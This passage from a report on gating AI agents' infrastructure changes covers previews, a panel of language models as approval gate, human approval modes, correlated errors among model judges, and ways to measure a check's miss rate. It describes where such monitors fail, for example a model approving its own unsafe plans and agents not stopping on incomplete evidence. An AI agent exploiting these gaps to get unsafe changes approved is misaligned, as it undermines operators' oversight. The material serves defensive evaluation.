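These two cases show what the design is for, but not how often it would miss a dependency or block a harmless change. AWS Config may also have no record of the dependency that matters. If a program on another company's network uses the server's address, the server could look unused to both OpenKedge and the agent. A traffic check would help only if the program were active during the check.

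One of the system's example rules prevents an agent with a low trust score from changing a business's operating status within an hour of a person changing it. A similar rule for firewalls would make an agent wait after an engineer's edit, even if the agent's preview showed no problem.

### A panel of models as the gate

Fixed rules can't easily judge whether a change is a sensible response to an incident. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix a database connection timeout and opens every port to the internet. The request is valid, and the agent has permission to make it. A reachability analyser would correctly report that the service can now contact the database.

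Their system sends each proposal, along with the evidence the agent collected, to a panel of language models. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and none of them can change the live system. The size of the panel depends on a risk score between 0 and 1:

```
base = max(share of system affected × privilege needed,
           γ × irreversibility,
           λ × data sensitivity)

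risk = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × uncertainty)
```

The company chooses γ, λ and η. Uncertainty rises when evidence is old or missing. If η is 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.5, a small change with a base score of 0.05 gets a risk score of 0.24, while a deletion with a base score of 0.90 rises only to 0.92. Old or missing evidence therefore raises the score most for changes that otherwise look safe.

In the tests, panels had two, four or seven members. Each approval counts in proportion to the model's authority and past reliability, and the total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk. A confident rejection from certain roles blocks the change regardless of the other votes.

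He and Yu tested the system five times on each of 370 scenarios that they had not used for tuning. Of these scenarios, 250 were safe and 120 were unsafe.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

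The mixed panel approved about 2 of the 600 unsafe proposals, while the proposing model approved 111. The panel's median decision time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

The comparison may make the panel look better than it is. The 18.5% comes from a model checking its own work, and the table has no result for one strong, independent model with the same evidence. The one-model panel used a small, fast model, while the mixed panel could also use two frontier models. Some of the improvement from 21.0% to 0.3% could therefore come from better models rather than a mix of different ones. The fixed rules never received the agent's written evidence, so they could not catch some of the hazards.

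The scenarios, which He and Yu generated from templates, were also easier than real operations because they included the relevant facts about the system. In one, the supplied data showed that a backup volume held the only usable copy of a database, and the panel had to notice this before approving a deletion. The test therefore measured how well models read evidence, which SafeActBench suggests they already do well. It did not measure whether an agent would have found that evidence. The main results also exclude another 30 scenarios in which some evidence was missing.

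Both authors list OpenKedge.io as their affiliation, and the panel is part of the OpenKedge framework. They designed the system, wrote the baseline's rules and checked the labels themselves. They acknowledge many limits, including that the results may change as providers update their models. When a simulation made the panel's members always fail on the same cases, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. The results are a good reason to try a mixed panel, but a company shouldn't expect a 0.3% error rate on its own changes.

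Even at the reported rates, most rejections could be false alarms. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals are unsafe, the panel would reject nearly all 10 and about 31 safe ones. Someone would then have to review about 41 rejections to find the unsafe proposals.

### What human approvers see

Some commercial agents build previews into their approval process. Pulumi, an infrastructure-as-code company, offers an agent called Neo with three approval modes:

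| Mode | When Neo needs approval |
|---|---|
| Review | Before running a preview, before applying an update and before opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) |
| Balanced | Before applying an update |
| Auto | Never |

According to Pulumi, the preview shows how many resources will change, the details of each change, and any errors or policy violations. The approver can open this output in the same task. Pulumi advises paying special attention to resources the update would replace, and running a final preview before merging the code in case something has changed.

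In Review mode, the first approval is for running the preview, so the approver doesn't yet have the result. Asking for approval still has some value, because a Pulumi preview runs the project's own program and needs cloud credentials. But people will nearly always accept this prompt, which may make them less careful with the next one.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a simpler process, in which Azure infrastructure operations need approval in Review mode. Microsoft says the software itself enforces this. Its summary of Review mode doesn't mention a preview, so an approver may see a sensible explanation and a command without a separate forecast of what the command will do.

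Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode and moving to Autonomous mode once the user is confident in the pattern. That confidence is justified only if the approvers would have noticed a bad proposal. Even with perfect approvers, a short trial may not be enough, because it may not include any bad proposals. If one proposal in 100 is harmful and the agent makes 30 in a month, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 is harmful.

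The evidence on how well people review previews is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) interviewed developers about how they test agents' work and what they inspect. Interviews can reveal people's habits, but not what share of bad changes they catch. He and Yu argue that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour become careless, but they didn't test human reviewers. Their 12-minute median time for human approval is an assumption.

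People can catch one problem and miss another, as the network engineers did when they found the typo in their list of differences but overlooked the detour. They can also be too slow, as Grigorev was with the oversized Terraform plan. A company could measure its reviewers by occasionally adding to the queue a proposal that has a known fault and is blocked from running.

### Do previews justify more autonomy?

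The vendors present previews and approvals as a way to let agents do more without supervision. Pulumi recommends combining Auto mode with read-only permissions, so that Neo can work unattended and produce a pull request without touching production. In Pulumi's planning mode, a person approves the whole plan and Neo can then proceed without step-by-step oversight. Microsoft describes its modes as "graduated trust". ECLoop's results support part of this argument, since requiring evidence made the coding agents more successful and slightly cheaper to run.

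A clean preview can make people stop looking for problems that it doesn't test. A clean Kubernetes dry run may look like a passing test suite, even though it never starts the changed program. A detailed plan can also make an agent's reasoning seem better than it is. Every line of the first DataTalks.Club plan followed correctly from the state file, but that file was empty.

The argument for autonomy is strongest when the agent's output is a pull request, because a person or a gate can still stop the change. It is weaker when the agent can apply the update itself, as Neo can in Auto mode with permission to update production. Neo then doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the preview. Automatic policy checks may still find a violation, but the company relies on the agent to notice any other problem in the preview and stop. SafeActBench found that agents often fail to stop when the evidence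 is incomplete.

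## How can the fidelity of a preview be measured?

To measure the fidelity of a preview, a company has to compare the preview's results with what happened when somebody actually made the changes. For each change, it records whether the preview passed it, flagged it or gave no result, and then whether the change did harm. These records give two rates:

- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful changes that the preview passed.
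- The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless changes that it flagged.

Medical researchers evaluate diagnostic tests in the same way. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) defines a test's *sensitivity* as the probability of a positive result in someone who has the condition, and its *specificity* as the probability of a negative result in someone who doesn't. A preview's miss rate is 1 minus its sensitivity, and its false alarm rate is 1 minus its specificity.

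A company should separately count the changes that its preview couldn't judge. Suppose the preview flags 24 of 40 harmful changes, passes 6, and gives no result for the other 10. Leaving out those 10 would give a detection rate of 80%, although the preview flagged only 60% of the harmful changes. The company should also state what its gate does when the preview gives no result, because a gate that blocks all such changes would stop 34 of the 40, or 85%.

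Stahlmann and colleagues report that medical studies often leave out inconclusive results, which can make a test look more accurate than it is, because only the clear cases remain. The same could easily happen with previews, because a network analyser is most likely to return "undetermined" for complicated networks, where mistakes are probably also more common.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

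Suppose a Kubernetes dry run passes change (b), which deploys a new image of the "reports" service and goes from 3 to 6 replicas. The agent makes the change at 3 a.m., after change (c) has opened the port to the database. Whether the dry run was right depends on which outcome the company compares it with:

| Outcome | What happens | The dry run's pass was |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster accepts the change | The API server stores the Deployment | Correct |
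| The change deploys | All six pods become ready | Correct |
| The service is healthy after an hour | It works normally at 4 a.m. | Correct |
| No user is harmed that day | The database runs out of connections at 9 a.m. | A missed failure |

A company that chose the outcome afterwards could report this dry run as either a success or a failure. Each outcome in the table is stricter than the one above it, so moving down can turn a correct pass into a missed failure, or a false alarm into a justified warning, but never the reverse.

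*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) uses two criteria to test a simulator in which a language model stands in for a service that another program depends on. The looser criterion requires responses to have the right status codes and structure, and the stricter one also requires the right values, such as whether a payment went through. Without the service's source code, the model met the looser criterion in 33% of scenarios and the stricter one in 18%.

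The person who decides whether a change did harm shouldn't know the preview's result. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that a medical test can look more accurate than it is if the person judging the outcome knows the test result. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the dry run passed may be quicker to blame an outage on something else.

### What a pass is worth

The figures in this example are invented. An agent proposes 1,000 changes, 50 of them harmful, and the company makes them all so that it can see every outcome:

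| | Preview flags it | Preview passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The preview misses 20 of the 50 harmful changes, a miss rate of 40%, and flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Before the preview, a change has a 5% chance of being harmful. Of the 875 changes that pass, 20 are harmful, or 2.3%, so a pass lowers that chance by a little more than half. Of the 125 flagged changes, 30 are harmful, so about three flags in four are false alarms.

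A single accuracy figure would hide this. The preview is correct on 885 of the 1,000 changes, or 88.5%. A program that passed every change would have a higher accuracy, 95%, without catching any problems.

The value of a pass also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If a better agent proposed only 5 harmful changes in 1,000, the same preview would pass 2 of them, and about 0.2% of the changes it passed would be harmful. But it would flag about 100 harmless changes for every 3 harmful ones. The miss rate and false alarm rate are therefore more useful to other companies than the share of passed changes that turned out harmful, provided their agents make similar kinds of mistakes.

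### Adding a second check

Suppose the company adds a second check with the same two rates and makes only the changes that pass both. If the two checks err independently, the second misses 40% of the 20 remaining harmful changes, which leaves 8, and flags 10% of the 855 harmless ones, which leaves about 770. About 1.0% of the changes that pass both checks are harmful. If the second check errs on exactly the same cases as the first, the share stays at 2.3%.

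Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If both have the same miss rate, the probability that both miss a harmful change is:

```
P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

m = miss rate of each check
r = correlation between their misses
    (0 = independent, 1 = always the same cases)
```

The table assumes that the false alarms have the same correlation as the misses:

| Correlation | Harmful changes that pass both checks | Share of passes that are harmful |
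|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 2.3% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some checks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes when judging which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On average, they were right about 92% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

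Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from one provider did. A company that asks three vendors' models to review a change may therefore learn little more than it would from asking one. The models in the study weren't reviewing infrastructure changes, though, so the overlap in errors may be different for an approval gate.

Separately written programs can also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program many times, using different models and programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts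 of the specification. A majority vote of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Two checks that share an input can both miss an error in it. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue that was checked by two methods, both using the same file of status codes. Some of the codes had the wrong meaning, so the two methods could never disagree about them. Somebody found the errors by reading the catalogue's own documentation. Similarly, a policy simulator and a formal proof would both miss a deny statement if the company had left it out of the policies it gave them.

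A second check adds the most when it uses different data from the first check or tests something the first check did not. An example is looking up an image in the image registry after a dry run.

### How many test changes are enough?

A company can estimate a preview's miss rate by testing it on changes already known to be harmful. Suppose the preview flags all 300 changes in such a test. A preview that misses 1% of harmful changes would have a 4.9% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of doing the same, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only miss rates above about 1%.

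Drug safety researchers use the "rule of 3" when they have observed no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit for its risk is 3/*n*. By the same rule, if a preview misses none of 100 harmful test changes, the upper limit for its miss rate is 3%, or 0.1% if it misses none of 3,000.

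The rule counts only harmful changes. If 5% of an agent's changes are harmful, the company would need to check about 6,000 changes to find 300 harmful ones, so it will usually have to create faulty changes itself. These also need to differ from one another, because 300 Deployments with misspelt image names would mostly test the same weakness. The test of He and Yu's mixed panel of models has this problem too. Its 600 unsafe proposals were 120 scenarios run five times each, so they provide less evidence than 600 different scenarios would.

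A count of zero is also weak evidence if nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. A company that stopped watching "reports" after an hour would not have connected the 9 a.m. failure with the deployment.

### The missing outcomes of blocked changes

In the invented example, the company made all 1,000 changes. A real gate would block the 125 that the preview flagged, and nobody would find out which of them would have been harmful. The records would show 20 harmful changes among the 875 that passed, but the miss rate also depends on the number of harmful changes among those blocked. It could be anywhere from 14% (20 of 145), if all the blocked changes would have been harmful, to 100% (20 of 20), if none would have been.

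Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail decisions, where researchers can see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. A gate hides a preview's successful catches but not its misses, so a good preview can look useless. In medicine, the bias is often the opposite. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, they overlook some of the first test's misses and overestimate its sensitivity.

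Staff sometimes override a block, which shows what a few of the blocked changes do, but they tend to pick changes that look safe to them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that researchers can correct for such choices only if they observe everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. An engineer who overrode a block after a phone call with the database team probably didn't record what they discussed.

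It is better to choose some of the blocked changes at random and make them in a test account, where they can't hurt users. Suppose the company tries 25 of the 125 and finds that 6 are harmful. That suggests 30 harmful changes among all 125, which gives the correct miss rate of 40%. But because the sample is small, the 95% range for the share of harmful changes runs from about 9% to 45%, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 63%.

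### Ways to find out what a change does

A test account is one of four common ways to obtain outcomes. They differ in how much of the real system they include and whether they can show what a blocked change would have done:

| Method | Widest outcome it can show | Can it test a blocked change? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Whether the API accepts a request | Yes | Features and rules that its developers left out |
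| Test account | Whether a test copy of the service works | Yes | Production's users, data and settings |
| Log-only policy | Harm to users | Yes, because it blocks nothing | Requests that nobody makes while it runs |
| Staged rollout | Harm to a few users | Only if someone overrides the gate | Damage that is rare, slow or outside the stage |

**Emulators.** A cloud emulator is a program that imitates a cloud service's API, usually on the developer's own computer. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues sent the same requests to five Azure and AWS services and to emulators of them. The emulators behaved differently from the real services in 94 of the 255 API operations (37%). The emulators' developers had listed 37 of those 94 operations as fully supported. The error rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers generated varied inputs to find as many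 differences as possible.

An agent might try to replace a storage container by deleting it and creating a new one with the same name. Azure's emulator deletes the container immediately, so the second step succeeds. The real service deletes it in the background, and creating the new one can fail until the deletion has finished. An agent that tested the plan only on the emulator could end up with no container.

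Mazhar and colleagues also ran the test suites of ten software projects on both the emulators and the real services, and results differed in five projects. Of the 100 tests that gave different results, 96 passed on the emulator and failed on the real service, although 79 of these came from one project. False alarms, where a test fails only on the emulator, were rare, probably because nine of the ten projects already used emulators for automated testing and their developers would have noticed and fixed any test that failed there.

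Many operations have no emulation. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined four AWS services and found that the emulator Moto covered 236 of their 731 operations, or about 32%. Moto also let a user delete a virtual network that still had an internet gateway, which AWS would refuse. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) notes that even where Moto covers an operation, it doesn't imitate the service's delays or request rate limits.

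An emulator may include an imitation of another preview. LocalStack's AWS emulator, for example, has its own policy simulator. According to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Simulator*, it works only for existing users, groups and roles and doesn't identify the policy statement that produced a result. An "allowed" from LocalStack's simulator for change (a) is weaker evidence than one from AWS's.

Language models may make emulators more complete. Bhatnagar and colleagues had a model read AWS's documentation and describe each resource as a *state machine*, a list of the states it can be in and the conditions for moving between them. The resulting emulator matched AWS on 11 of 12 sequences of requests. When the same model wrote the emulator's code directly, the emulator matched on 3. Twelve sequences are too few for a reliable error rate, but the difference between the methods is large.

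Developers can also keep correcting an emulator by comparing it with the real service. Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes running the same test suite on live AWS and an emulator. When a test fails on the emulator, AI agents fix the emulator rather than the test. This method finds only the differences that the suite tests for. Cloud providers could do better because they know how their services work. *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services (Operational Systems)* (Jaber, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AWS already has models of S3 accurate enough to serve as its "de facto specifications". Mazhar and colleagues suggest that providers could turn such models into emulators.

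A language model can serve as the emulator for a company's own services. Zhang's simulator, given a service's source code, returned the right values in 93% of 110 scenarios, while replaying recorded responses succeeded in at most 1%. In one scenario, a payment service declines charges above $100, but the replay approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no declined payment. Most of the simulator's advantage came from seeing the source code, and a stronger model without the code did only slightly better. A company can supply the code for its own services, such as "reports", but not for AWS.

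A simulator's responses can also each be plausible but inconsistent with earlier steps. If an agent deletes a file, an attempt to read it twenty steps later should fail. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) test for this in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*. They let an agent work in a simulated environment, then replay its actions in the real one to see whether they are still valid. Their multi-step tests used text games, but a company could do the same with an emulator and a test account.

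**Test accounts.** A test account uses the provider's real control plane, so it would have exposed the problem with the storage container. It can also be cheap. Mazhar and colleagues paid $74.50 to run one project's 189 storage tests 500 times on Azure, or about 15 cents per run of all 189. They consider this a significant cost, but it is small compared with the cost of an outage. Tests that start servers or databases cost more and take longer.

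To save money, Mazhar and colleagues built a tool that runs each test on the emulator first. It repeats the test on the real service only if the test uses an operation known to differ between the two, or a sequence of requests that the tool hasn't already compared with the real service. This avoided all the paid requests in one project and none in another.

A test account can still differ from production in its quotas, organisation policies and manual edits. It also has no user traffic unless the company simulates it. All three changes to "reports" could succeed there, because a test database that nobody uses would never reach its limit of 100 connections.

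Some systems can record a policy violation without blocking the request. Kubernetes' Pod Security Admission, for example, has an audit mode that records a forbidden pod in the cluster's log but lets it run. A company can run its whole gate this way for a trial period, recording what the gate would have blocked while letting every change go ahead. The company then sees the outcome of every change, which removes the bias caused by blocked changes. But the gate provides no protection during the trial, so this makes sense only for changes that are easy to undo.

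The method also works for testing a new restriction on live requests. AWS did something similar when it ran its new authorisation engine alongside the old one. A log-only policy evaluates each request with its actual context, which a replay of old logs does not, but both can miss rare requests. A 30-day trial that starts at a random time has a 70% chance of missing a job that runs every 100 days.

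In a **staged rollout**, the company applies a change to a small part of the production system, watches that part, and extends the change further if nothing goes wrong. With automatic rollback, a program undoes the change if a measure such as the error rate passes a limit. Of the four methods, only a staged rollout tests a change on real users while limiting how many it can hurt.

Suppose the agent adds replicas of "reports" one at a time during the busiest hour, when each uses 20 database connections and the administrator uses 10. Four replicas bring the total to 90, within the limit of 100. The fifth brings it to 110, the database starts refusing connections, and the program goes back to four. The rollout exposes the problem that the previews missed, but it wouldn't have done so at 3 a.m., when each replica uses fewer connections.

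A small stage can also miss a rare fault. By the rule of three, 3,000 requests without an error can't rule out an error rate as high as 0.1%. A stage limits the damage only if the change's effects stay inside it, which they didn't in Cloudflare's November outage. Automatic rollback can't restore a deleted database, so a company should rehearse deletions on a copy.
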